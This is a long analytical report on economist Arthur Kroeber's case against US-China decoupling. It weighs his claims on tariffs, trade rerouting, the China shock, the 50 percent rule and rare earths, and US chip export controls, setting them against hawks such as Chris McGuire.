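# Arthur Kroeber's case against US-China technological decoupling and his disagreements with China tech hawks

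## Arthur Kroeber and the US restrictions he criticizes

Arthur Kroeber is an analyst of the Chinese economy and the founder of Gavekal Dragonomics, a research firm with offices in Beijing and Hong Kong. He argues that the United States can neither isolate China nor stop its technological rise, and that Americans would do better to rebuild their own industrial strength. Since 2018, US presidents of both parties have put tariffs on Chinese goods and limited the technology Chinese companies may buy. Kroeber doubts the claim, made by supporters of these measures, that outside pressure can hold back an economy of China's size in the areas that matter most and that the benefits justify the drawbacks.

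### Career and publications

Kroeber first went to China in 1985. He lived there more or less full time until 2015 and now lives mainly in New York, he told Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why China's manufacturing economy is dominating* (2025). According to his firm's biography, Gavekal's *Arthur Kroeber*, he covered Asian economies as a journalist for 15 years before co-founding Dragonomics in Beijing in 2002. Dragonomics merged in 2011 with Gavekal, a Hong Kong financial services company, and he became head of research for the combined business. He joined New York University's business school in 2018 and has taught executives there about China's economic rise, according to his faculty page, NYU Stern's *Arthur Kroeber*.

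His book *China's Economy: What Everyone Needs to Know* came out in 2016, with a second edition in 2020, and many university courses assign it. Most of his shorter commentary concerns money and growth, and the contributions that the online magazine ChinaFile lists for him between 2015 and 2024 deal with the currency, capital outflows, stimulus and debt. Dan Wang contributed a good deal to the firm's technology research. In the acknowledgments of *Breakneck*, Wang (2025) recalls a lunch with Kroeber in New York in 2016 that led to an assignment to study Chinese technology, and to years in Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai. Wang has since moved to Stanford's Hoover Institution. In *The Real China Model*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, Wang and Kroeber (2025) credit China's success to power grids, digital networks and a skilled industrial workforce as much as to subsidies.

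Artificial intelligence is a more recent subject for Kroeber, who told Patel, "I don't pretend to understand AI very well." This is relevant because AI chips are now the main target of the controls he criticizes.

Gavekal sells its research to investors, so Kroeber has a commercial reason to forecast correctly whether a Chinese company will survive an American ban. He also has a stake in economic links with China staying open, since demand for his firm's work presumably depends on foreigners having money at risk there. Neither fact settles whether a given argument of his is sound, and he does not write like a promoter, since he and Wang describe outright fraud in state-funded chip projects, falling prices and companies that barely make a profit. The bias to watch for is in how they judge US sanctions, where much of their evidence is revenue. Huawei's revenue had recovered by 2024, and the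 chipmaker SMIC's had doubled since 2020. Investors naturally look at revenue first, but a defense official would be more likely to ask how many advanced chips the two companies can make.

### Terms

Decoupling means cutting the trade, investment and technology links between two economies, wholly or in chosen sectors. Jon Bateman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2020), called the word an appealing metaphor that suggests unplugging a single cable, but he saw a selective reduction in ties at the time, mostly in technology. The China Story's *Conscious Decoupling* describes decoupling as a choice to give up some of the economic benefits of openness for other national interests. It argues that the process tends to reinforce itself because the United States and China face something like what Cold War scholars called a security dilemma over technology, in which steps that one state takes for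 its own safety alarm the other, which responds in kind.

Export controls ban the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require the seller to get a license first. US rules can also apply abroad, for instance to a foreign factory that makes chips with American tools. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under license. For many of these organizations, officials deny license applications by default.

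"Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's name for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, with other trade left open. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, popularized the phrase. People in the debate disagree about which technologies to control, though few object to the idea in the abstract. Critics complain that the list keeps growing.

### US measures since 2018

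The first Trump administration mostly went after particular goods and particular companies:

- April 2018: the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a maker of telecom equipment, after finding that ZTE had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. It lifted the ban in July, once ZTE had paid a penalty.
- June 2018: Trump announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, the first of several rounds. A partial settlement, the Phase One deal, followed in January 2020.
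- October 2018: the department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List.
- May 2019: it added Huawei, the telecom and smartphone company. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.
- December 2020: it added SMIC, China's largest foundry, a factory business that makes chips to other companies' designs.

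Biden kept these measures and added controls that applied to China as a whole:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department required licenses for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2023 and December 2024: it tightened the rules, first to catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits, then to cover the high-speed memory that AI chips need and more kinds of equipment.

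Trump's second term brought a sharper escalation and then a partial retreat:

- April 2025: US tariffs on Chinese goods climbed to 145 percent and China retaliated. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?* describes the episode as a brief test of "uncontrolled decoupling." The two governments cut the rates in May.
- July 2025: the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. Wang and Kroeber, writing the next month, called the chips "leading-edge," but the H20 was a model that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the earlier limits.
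- September 2025: the 50 percent rule extended blacklist restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with much wider controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in high-performance magnets.
- 30 October 2025: Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the 50 percent rule for a year, and China paused its October controls.
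- December 2025: Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the H20.

The truce left the Huawei and SMIC listings and the 2022 chip rules in place, but it changed how US officials behaved. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration held back from new export controls or sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the truce. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit by a US president in almost a decade. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip controls, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), which also reports that Beijing had itself begun to restrict imports of American chips. That month the administration reportedly cleared H200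 sales to ten Chinese firms, according to BISI's *Trump-Xi Summit*.

Congress, by contrast, has moved toward tighter controls. Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a bill to block the H200 sales. According to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills in April 2026, and the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, was also moving through Congress.

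The suspensions agreed in Busan were due to expire on 10 November 2026 unless the governments extended them, according to Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business*. Relations between the leaders were cordial that month. Trump signed on to a joint statement with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, according to a news report that Tooze (2026) quoted on 5 December in *Snubbing Bretton Woods. Betting on gold in Ebola-country*. The points in that report concern the International Criminal Court and United Nations reform, so they are weak evidence about chip policy. Kroeber framed his critique against a policy of steady tightening, but US policy is now more mixed. Large parts of the control system remain, and the White House has been willing to trade some of it away.

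### How far to separate

Robert Lighthizer, US trade representative in Trump's first term, comes closest among prominent figures to favoring a general separation. In his book *No Trade Is Free* (2023), he calls for "strategic decoupling," which would combine tariffs high enough to balance trade with China, tight limits on investment in both directions, and an end to technological dependence. Even he would let trade continue where it is balanced and serves American interests. A complete break has few serious advocates, and arguments against one do not by themselves refute Lighthizer's position.

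A second group cares much more about compute, the computing capacity available to train and run AI models, than about the trade balance. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese pressure over rare earths frightened the administration into a truce that may sacrifice long-term technological advantage for short-term calm. Sullivan was blunter about the H200 decision, telling *The New York Times*, "We are literally handing away our advantage."

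"China tech hawk" is common shorthand for people in both camps, though not all of them accept the term. Someone can hold one position without the other, for example by supporting a near-total ban on AI chip sales but not objecting to imports of Chinese furniture.

Bateman takes a more selective view. In his 2022 Carnegie report, *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, he argues that officials should tie each restriction to a defined aim, weigh its costs, and put more of their effort into American strengths. When the October 2022 rules appeared, he warned that Biden had committed the country to rapid decoupling with too little regard for the consequences. Michael McFaul, a Stanford political scientist and former US ambassador to Moscow, also rejects wholesale decoupling in *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (2025), but he accepts limits on sensitive technology.

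Part of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance and spread. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* ties the case for looser controls to that question. If machines that outperform people at nearly everything are only a few years away, a short delay for China could be decisive. If AI spreads more slowly through the economy, as electricity did, the lost sales and the push toward Chinese self-reliance matter more. Kroeber leans toward the slower view. He treats AI as a basic enabling technology, like the internet, and expects most of the economic gain to come from applications.

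### Kroeber's own position

Kroeber favors more openness than Bateman does, but he does not oppose all restrictions. Speaking to Patel, he accepted the two main security objections to Chinese investment in the United States. The first is that factories now generate large amounts of data, and it is hard to know where the data goes. The second is that almost any technology can have a military use, so the old practice of controlling only a small class of dual-use goods no longer works well. He called this "a legitimate concern" and wanted such investment "very carefully regulated." He also thinks that China's trade surpluses and weak domestic demand cause real trouble for other countries.

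He rejects the Cold War as a model. He told Patel that China is too large and too closely tied to other economies for the United States to contain it, and that no strategy will work if it relies on China to "accept arbitrary limits on what it can do." He thinks a different government in Beijing would want much the same military strength and technological independence.

Kroeber is less categorical about the chip controls than his reputation might suggest. He and Wang want the United States to keep its overall technological lead, and they say outright that it should eliminate Trump's tariffs, but they do not call for eliminating the chip rules. They argue that the controls have had mixed results and that refining them further will not halt China's progress. Someone could accept this and still keep the rules to slow China modestly, which is roughly where Bateman's approach leads.

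His earlier statements share the main points of his current case but differ in places. In June 2018, during the ZTE affair, he said in Asia Society's *What's Next for U.S.-China Economic Relations?* (2018) that bringing China into the world economy had been the right policy but that "it had an expiration date." China had grown powerful and gone its own way, he argued, so any president elected in 2016 would have needed a new approach. He blamed the pain of American workers chiefly on domestic policy, as he does now. CSCC's *Arthur Kroeber*, a summary for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Study of Contemporary China, covers a later talk on the origins of the rivalry. In that talk he gave weight to American grievances over unequal market access and intellectual property, and concluded that full decoupling was impossible. He preferred a comparison with Japan in 1985, when US officials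 used specific trade restrictions in industries such as semiconductors. The summary is a loose guide to his words (it misdates China's entry into the World Trade Organization by about five years), but the comparison suggests some tolerance for narrow, negotiated limits.

Kroeber's estimate of who depends on whom has changed most. In 2018 he cited Chinese dependence on American components as proof that the two economies could not separate, saying of ZTE that without them "they're dead within weeks." By 2025 he and Wang described Chinese companies as far less reliant on American suppliers than a decade earlier. In October of that year, on the Trumponomics episode *Why China Is Gaining the Upper Hand in Trump's Trade War*, he said that both countries were using their economic networks as instruments of power and that Beijing seemed to have the advantage. His account of lost factory jobs has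 shifted too. In 2018 he called China's entry into the world economy "a huge shock" and one cause of the losses. In 2025 he granted that it had "some impact" but attributed most of the long decline to technology.

Kroeber still concludes that separation will not work, but one of his main arguments for that conclusion has reversed, partly because Chinese firms did replace many American parts. The reversal also leaves him open to an objection from the hawks. If the United States could once have crippled a company like ZTE within weeks, it had real leverage, and the remaining question is whether it still has any in advanced chips. Kroeber made all of these statements before the H200 decision of December 2025, so they do not address a policy in which Washington sells China better chips and Beijing hesitates to buy them.

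## Tariffs, trade links and the attempt to isolate China

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kroeber argued against isolating China. He said the American and Chinese economies are tied together far more closely than the American and Soviet economies ever were, and that other countries will not join a bloc against their main trading partner. He also argued that a change of regime would not solve the problem, because any Chinese government that ran the country well would want a strong military and its own technology. He concluded that the rivalry has no end point: "There's no winning, there's no losing, there's just managing."

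The third step is the hardest to test because it concerns hypothetical governments. Kroeber notes that China has 14 land neighbors, several of them with nuclear weapons, and no protector like the one Japan has in the United States. He thinks every Chinese government since the mid-nineteenth century has tried to make the country's core technology at home. He seems right about the goal, but less so about its urgency. By his own account, Chinese carmakers relied on foreign partners for nearly all their technology for about 25 years. A government can want to make its own technology and still tolerate relying on foreign suppliers for decades, and US policy may affect how long it does so.

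China hawks Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the United States should try to win the contest with China, not just manage it. Kroeber responds by pointing to China's size, which he puts at a fifth of the world economy and a third of global manufacturing.

### Kroeber's trade and investment figures

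Kroeber correctly says that the Soviet Union never accounted for more than about 1 percent of US trade. In 1979, when trade was high by Cold War standards, the two countries exchanged about $4.5 billion of goods, a little over 1 percent of the US total.

Kroeber says China's share peaked at 17 percent about ten years ago, which is close to the 16.4 percent in Census Bureau goods data for 2017. But his statement that the share has "come down a little bit on the surface" understates the change. The share had fallen by a third, to 10.9 percent, by 2024, and US imports from China dropped by roughly 30 percent in 2025.

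Kroeber's weakest figure is for US corporate investment in China, which he puts at $600 billion or more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put the stock of US direct investment there at about $127 billion at the end of 2023. He gave no source and may have meant a broader measure, such as the total assets of American-owned companies in China. He is right that those companies sell far more inside China than the United States exports to it.

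Kroeber says that 140 countries trade more with China than with the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts the number at 145 economies for 2023. These counts give Laos the same weight as Germany, though, and they combine imports with exports. Vietnam buys more from China than from any other country but sells the most to the United States, so it has reason to fear trade restrictions by either one.

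### Goods that arrive through third countries

Kroeber argues that China's share of US trade is basically unchanged when one includes Chinese goods that arrive through other countries. Customs statistics assign a product's whole value to the last country that substantially transformed it. If a factory in Vietnam builds a $100 router from $60 of Chinese parts, the US records $100 of imports from Vietnam and nothing from China. Some exporters illegally relabel Chinese goods. Companies can also legally move final assembly to another country, and Wang and Kroeber cite the plants that the Chinese carmaker BYD is setting up in Brazil and Hungary as one way around tariff barriers. The economist Caroline Freund and colleagues, in *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (2023), found that the countries replacing China in the US market tended to be deeply tied into Chinese supply chains.

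Rerouting hides a good deal of continued dependence on China, but "unchanged" is probably too strong. The fall in China's direct share of US imports between 2017 and 2024 amounts to about $300 billion of trade a year. To offset it, the Chinese content of imports from other countries would have had to grow by the same amount, which is more than twice the value of everything the United States bought from Vietnam in 2024.

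In *The Cost of Decoupling with China*, published by the Hoover Institution in August 2026, the economists David Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg estimate that a gradual, predictable break would lower long-run US consumption by about 0.6 percent. Many hawks would willingly accept that loss, and the estimate is a serious challenge to Kroeber, who argues that the depth of the ties makes separation impractical. Baqaee and Malmberg also find that a sudden break would cost much more. The United States does not control the pace alone, however, because China can cut off supplies at any time.

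### Whether other countries would join a bloc

Kroeber says Beijing anticipated a US-led alliance and made itself too useful for other countries to give up, rather than building a rival bloc. Countries in Southeast Asia and Latin America buy industrial parts and consumer goods from China, and he expects their governments to refuse any invitation to join an alliance against it. Dodwell (2026), in *Trump's latest tariff tantrum unlikely to end well for the US*, likewise expected that efforts to "China-proof" supply chains would drive US foreign policy and probably fail.

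No such bloc has formed, but several large economies have raised their own trade barriers. The European Union added duties on Chinese electric cars in October 2024, and in January 2026 Mexico raised tariffs to as much as 50 percent on many goods from China and other countries with which it has no trade deal. Wang and Kroeber list coordinated protectionism among the risks to China, but they expect Beijing to overcome it because most countries have no cost-effective alternative to Chinese products.

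It is also hard to say how a serious attempt at a coalition would have gone, because the Trump administration has put tariffs on the countries it would need. Its latest tariff proposals cover the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as China. Rodrigo Balbontin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that wants a tougher line on Chinese trade practices, objected to investigating 16 economies at once. He wrote in *Comments to USTR Regarding Section 301 Investigations* (2026) that this risked diluting the blame that belonged to China.

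### The 2025 tariffs and their replacements

Kroeber told Patel that the Trump administration had negotiated on the assumption that China's economy was so weak that China would give in as soon as tariffs hit. He called this "a ridiculous idea." His description fits the view of at least one official. In April 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was playing with "a pair of twos," because it sold the United States about five times as much as it bought. China then matched the US increases almost step for step and restricted rare earths, and both governments backed down in May. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, but China's total exports rose by more than 5 percent.

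In February 2026 the Supreme Court also struck down most of Trump's tariffs, ruling that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, did not give him the power to impose them. Other tariffs, some dating from 2018, stayed in place, according to McClelland and Wong's *TPC Tariff Tracker* (2026). Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors* notes that those from Trump's first term cover $370 billion of Chinese imports. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) reports that refunds offset nearly half of the tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year.

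The administration first filled the gap with a temporary global tariff. Since July it has used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries that engage in unreasonable or discriminatory trade practices. On 25 November it proposed new duties on 14 economies that it accuses of producing more factory goods than their markets can absorb. China would face a 20 percent duty on most products, according to PBS News' *How Trump's newest tariffs could impact Americans and the economy* (2026). Earlier duties would bring the total to 45 percent for some Chinese goods, though the administration has also proposed exempting $30 billion of Chinese goods, as Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports. The duties are unlikely to start before February or March because a hearing is set for 25 January.

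Yale's Budget Lab tracks the average US tariff on imports from all countries. Its figures come here from 정 (2026), in *트럼프 새 관세 시행 땐 美 세입 감소분 80% 보전 전망*, a report for the Korean outlet inews24:

| Date | Average effective US tariff |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.5% |
| April 2025, at the peak | nearly 23% |
| February 2026, just before the ruling | 13.8% |
| November 2026 | 11.2% |
| If the new proposals take effect | 13.9% |

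The tariffs have not brought the manufacturing boom Trump promised, according to The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026). It cites a Tax Foundation estimate that they cost the average household about $1,000 in 2025. Wang and Kroeber pointed to a loss of more than 10,000 factory jobs between April and July 2025. They attributed the loss to American factories importing many of their inputs and to companies putting off investment when they cannot tell what the tariff will be. Official payroll data later showed a larger loss for the year as a whole.

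Defenders of the tariffs can reply that a factory takes years to plan and build, so a year or two of payroll data proves little. But a company will build a factory because of a tariff only if it expects the tariff to last, and since early 2025 the rates have changed with threats, truces and a court ruling. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, goes further than Kroeber, concluding that US trade restrictions since 2018 have done little to change China's path while costing American companies and consumers a good deal.

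### Factory jobs and the "China shock"

Kroeber also disputes the historical argument for the tariffs. He says that manufacturing's share of US employment has fallen in a straight line since 1946, and that the decline shows no effect from Japan, the North American trade agreement or China, only "the march of technological progress."

Factories' share of all jobs did fall fairly steadily, from about a third to about 8 percent, but the number of factory workers did not. From the mid-1980s to 2000 that number changed little, and the share shrank because employment elsewhere grew. Between early 2000 and early 2010 the number fell from about 17 million to 11.5 million. That decade included two recessions and China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

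In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated China's effect by comparing 722 commuting zones in the mainland United States, areas within which most people both live and work. They measured how much each zone's industries competed with the goods China was starting to export. A furniture town counted as highly exposed, and a town making products that China did not export counted as barely exposed. Because imports can also rise when Americans buy more of everything, they used the growth of Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries to estimate how much of the increase came from China's growing capacity.

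"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that the share of a commuting zone's working-age population employed in manufacturing fell by about 0.6 percentage points for every $1,000 of added Chinese imports per worker. In its main estimate, Chinese competition accounts for about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. A later paper, written with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, covered 1999 to 2011 and estimated total losses of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including the effects on suppliers and local spending.

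Kroeber's "some impact" is compatible with a quarter, but his trend line cannot rule out an effect of this size, and the losses were heavily concentrated in particular towns. The method compares more exposed places with less exposed ones, so it can miss gains spread across the whole country, such as jobs at companies that buy cheap Chinese parts. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found in 2019 that growth in US exports had offset much of the job loss.

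This research supports Kroeber more on the remedy. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in 2021 that the hardest-hit places still had depressed employment in 2019, long after the import surge had leveled off. This fits his complaint that Washington did too little for the people who lost out. In *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), written with Anne Beck, they found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment in the protected industries, while foreign retaliation had reduced employment, mainly in farming.

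### The case for tariffs

Kroeber agrees with the other side more than his remarks on Trump suggest. He objects to China's surpluses and weak domestic demand, and he thinks large countries have good reason to keep a varied industrial base. He also thinks the loss of factory work damaged the American social contract, and he said that some outside pressure on Beijing to rebalance "would be good."

China's trade surplus has grown since. Wang and Kroeber put it at almost a trillion dollars in 2025, more than double the figure five years earlier, and Chinese customs later reported about $1.2 trillion for that year. In its fact sheet on the investigations, the Office of the US Trade Representative treats large or persistent surpluses as a sign of excess capacity. Eduardo Porter, a journalist critical of Trump's tariffs, agrees in *The trade war with China is not over* (2026) that China cannot keep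 combining huge export growth with no import growth.

A US tariff on Chinese goods tends to send them elsewhere, as it did in 2025, rather than reduce China's overall surplus, because a country that saves more than it invests at home must run a surplus with somebody. Pressure from many large importers at once would be harder for Beijing to avoid, but that would require a coalition that Kroeber thinks impossible. A more realistic use of tariffs is to preserve a particular industry that the United States would want in a war, though buyers would pay higher prices.

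### The 50 percent rule and rare earths

The sharpest confrontation between the two governments came in the autumn of 2025, over a US export rule. Until then, the Entity List covered only the organizations it named. Supporters of a broader rule argued that Chinese companies set up new subsidiaries faster than the Commerce Department could list them, The Wire China reported. On 29 September, the department issued the 50 percent rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. This was less than two weeks after trade talks that had seemed to calm the dispute, according to the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank.

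In a research note that the *South China Morning Post* quoted and the China Speakers Bureau reposted, Kroeber wrote that this supposedly technical change was "far from technical." He estimated that it would add "probably" thousands or tens of thousands of companies to the blacklist, and that exporters would have to investigate who owned their customers. Other counts support the upper part of his range. The Wire China (2025) reported an increase from about 1,400 Chinese companies to more than 20,000. Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"* reports that the risk firm Kharon also expected tens of thousands, starting from a wider group of about 3,400 entities.

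One of the companies affected was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its majority owner, the Chinese firm Wingtech, was already on the list. Van Gerven (2025) reported in *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions* that Nexperia called the rule "too broad and too heavy-handed" and planned to appeal. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, and a week later an Amsterdam court suspended its Chinese chief executive. Kroeber explained the takeover as necessary to keep the company's access to the US market.

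Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption, so American pressure predated the rule. They also showed that Nexperia's managers had accused him of steering orders to another company he owned. China responded by barring Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting some components, as TechInsights' *Will China's Export Controls on Nexperia Spark a New Front* (2025) describes, and carmakers on several continents were soon short of chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

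China's larger response came on 9 October. It had already restricted seven rare earths in April, and US manufacturers had shut down some production because licenses were slow to arrive even after the May truce, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The new rules covered any product, made anywhere, in which Chinese rare earths accounted for more than 0.1 percent of the value, according to a speaker on ChinaTalk, who compared them to the American practice of controlling foreign goods that contain US technology. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, presented them as an answer to the 50 percent rule. Asia Times reports that China processes 85 to 90 percent of the world's rare earths and that Trump threatened on 10 October to add a 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later, in Busan, both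 sides suspended their measures.

Kroeber said that October that Beijing seemed to have the advantage. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is in the stronger position if both sides keep escalating. The episode fits either view. Washington had defended its rule as closing an obvious loophole but shelved it within six weeks. China also shelved its broadest controls, however, and the American chip restrictions stayed in force.

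Much depends on how long a confrontation lasts, because a shortage of magnets can stop a car plant within weeks, while a shortage of advanced chips does its damage over years. Porter writes that the United States is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on mines and processing plants, which should weaken China's hold in time. But the exposure is still large, and he cites an International Energy Agency estimate that losing Chinese magnets would cost the US and European economies about $1.5 trillion a year. On that evidence, Kroeber is right about a short confrontation, and McGuire's view is more plausible for a long one, provided that US politicians can tolerate the economic damage of the opening months.

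The US and China agreed to extend their trade truce in September 2026, just before Xi's visit to Washington, as Rao (2026) reported in *Washington and Beijing extend trade truce despite simmering tensions*. The visit produced no big public breakthroughs, according to Holland and Brunnstrom's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump plans to host Xi at the Group of 20 summit in Florida this month. The US suspension of the 50 percent rule now runs to 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension by two months for 16 American entities it had blacklisted in April 2025.

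Lubin (2026), in *China and its trading partners are moving towards an economic peace*, thinks Beijing has embraced stability with the United States and Europe, but calls the peace fragile because China's currency and export model still cause friction. Porter is more pessimistic and thinks both governments are using the lull to prepare for the next round. The truce expires 15 days before the hearing on the new US tariffs.

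## Whether export controls slow China's chip and AI industries

Wang and Kroeber think US export controls have done more to push Chinese companies toward self-reliance than to hold them back. In *The Real China Model*, they write that the restrictions set off a "Sputnik moment" in China. McGuire and other supporters of the controls, looking at some of the same companies, think China's AI chip industry is falling further behind.

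### How a ban could help Chinese firms

The argument is that a Chinese phone maker that can buy a proven American chip has little reason to gamble on a local one, so the local supplier gets few orders and little practice. A ban forces the phone maker to buy locally. The supplier then gains customers it could not have won on quality, and it can spend the revenue on improving. China's carmakers, by contrast, could rely on foreign joint-venture partners for their technology. Kroeber said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Chinese partners "sat around and clipped coupons."

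However, few of the many countries that want their own chip industry manage to build one. Wang and Kroeber credit China's progress to its deep infrastructure, their term for the transport, digital and power networks and the skilled workforce that many industries rely on. China generates more electricity than the United States and the European Union combined, and its industrial workforce of more than 70 million is the largest in the world. Those workers and their managers also have process knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by making things. Someone in Shenzhen might assemble iPhones one year and drones or car batteries a few years later.

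Wang and Kroeber illustrate this with Xiaomi, a phone company that announced in 2021 that it would invest $10 billion in electric cars and was selling them by 2024. Apple had far more money but gave up on its own car that year, after a decade of work. Xiaomi could draw on nearby battery makers, electronics suppliers and experienced workers.

Advanced chips are a harder test of the theory than cars. The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire grants that China is very good at learning to make what it used to import, but he calls chips "the single hardest thing on earth" for it to master, because Chinese firms cannot get the tools. Factories also gain process knowledge through practice, and they cannot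 practice using the newest tools without having them.

### ZTE, Fujian Jinhua, Huawei, SMIC and DeepSeek

Wang and Kroeber acknowledge that ZTE and Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed in 2018 after losing American technology. They say more capable companies recovered, with help from Washington lawyers and lobbyists. ZTE's survival is poor evidence of resilience because it depended on Trump lifting the ban.

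Huawei's revenue fell from 859 billion yuan in 2019 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion in 2024. Along the way, the company spent billions on replacing American chips. SMIC's revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020 to $8.0 billion in 2024, and it learned to make seven-nanometer chips, which many observers had thought unlikely after the sanctions. ("Seven-nanometer" is the name of a chip generation, and lower numbers are more advanced. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began mass production of that generation in 2018.)

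This progress was expensive. China has put more than $100 billion of direct state support into chips since 2014, and Wang and Kroeber write that some projects were frauds and that businesspeople and officials stole from legitimate ones. Courts have jailed more than a dozen senior industry figures since 2022, including the head of the national chip fund, and two sitting ministers of industry lost their jobs over corruption. Subsidies also keep weak companies in business, which drives down prices and leaves better firms less money for research. Wang and Kroeber regard the waste as a side effect of a successful strategy.

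Huawei's revenue shows that sanctions did not destroy the company, but not whether they slowed its growth, which depends on how large it would otherwise have become. Its revenue had roughly tripled in the five years before 2019. If it had then grown by only 5 percent a year, it would have reached about 1.1 trillion yuan in 2024, about a quarter more than the actual figure. SMIC's growth fits Wang and Kroeber's mechanism better, because Chinese chip designers that could no longer use foreign factories had to move their orders to Chinese ones. But most of SMIC's sales come from older kinds of chip.

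McGuire compares Huawei's AI chips before and after the US controls. In 2019 Huawei designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, at least on paper, and TSMC manufactured it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire says Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and that the one it made then was substantially worse. If he is right, the controls left Huawei years behind Nvidia, whose designs it had been able to match.

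DeepSeek, whose reasoning model impressed Silicon Valley in January 2025, is weaker evidence against export controls than Wang and Kroeber suggest. It trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Its success shows what a talented team can do with a modest number of good chips, but not much about the effect of the later, tighter rules. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

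### The gap in computing power

McGuire compares the two countries' chip industries by multiplying the number of AI chips each produces by their performance. For 2025 he generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips, four times the US government's estimate. Nvidia made about 4.5 million, or 5.6 times as many, and the best American chips were about five times as powerful. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap of about 28 to 1. Because some of Nvidia's chips were an older, weaker model, McGuire put Huawei's output by this measure at about 5 percent of Nvidia's. On the same generous assumptions, he expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

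Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reached a similar result for 2026. It converts each company's chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022:

| 2026 estimate | Huawei | Nvidia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| Average performance (H100 = 1) | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

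Even Huawei's 4 percent overstates what China can make alone. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the rules. The tightest limit now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

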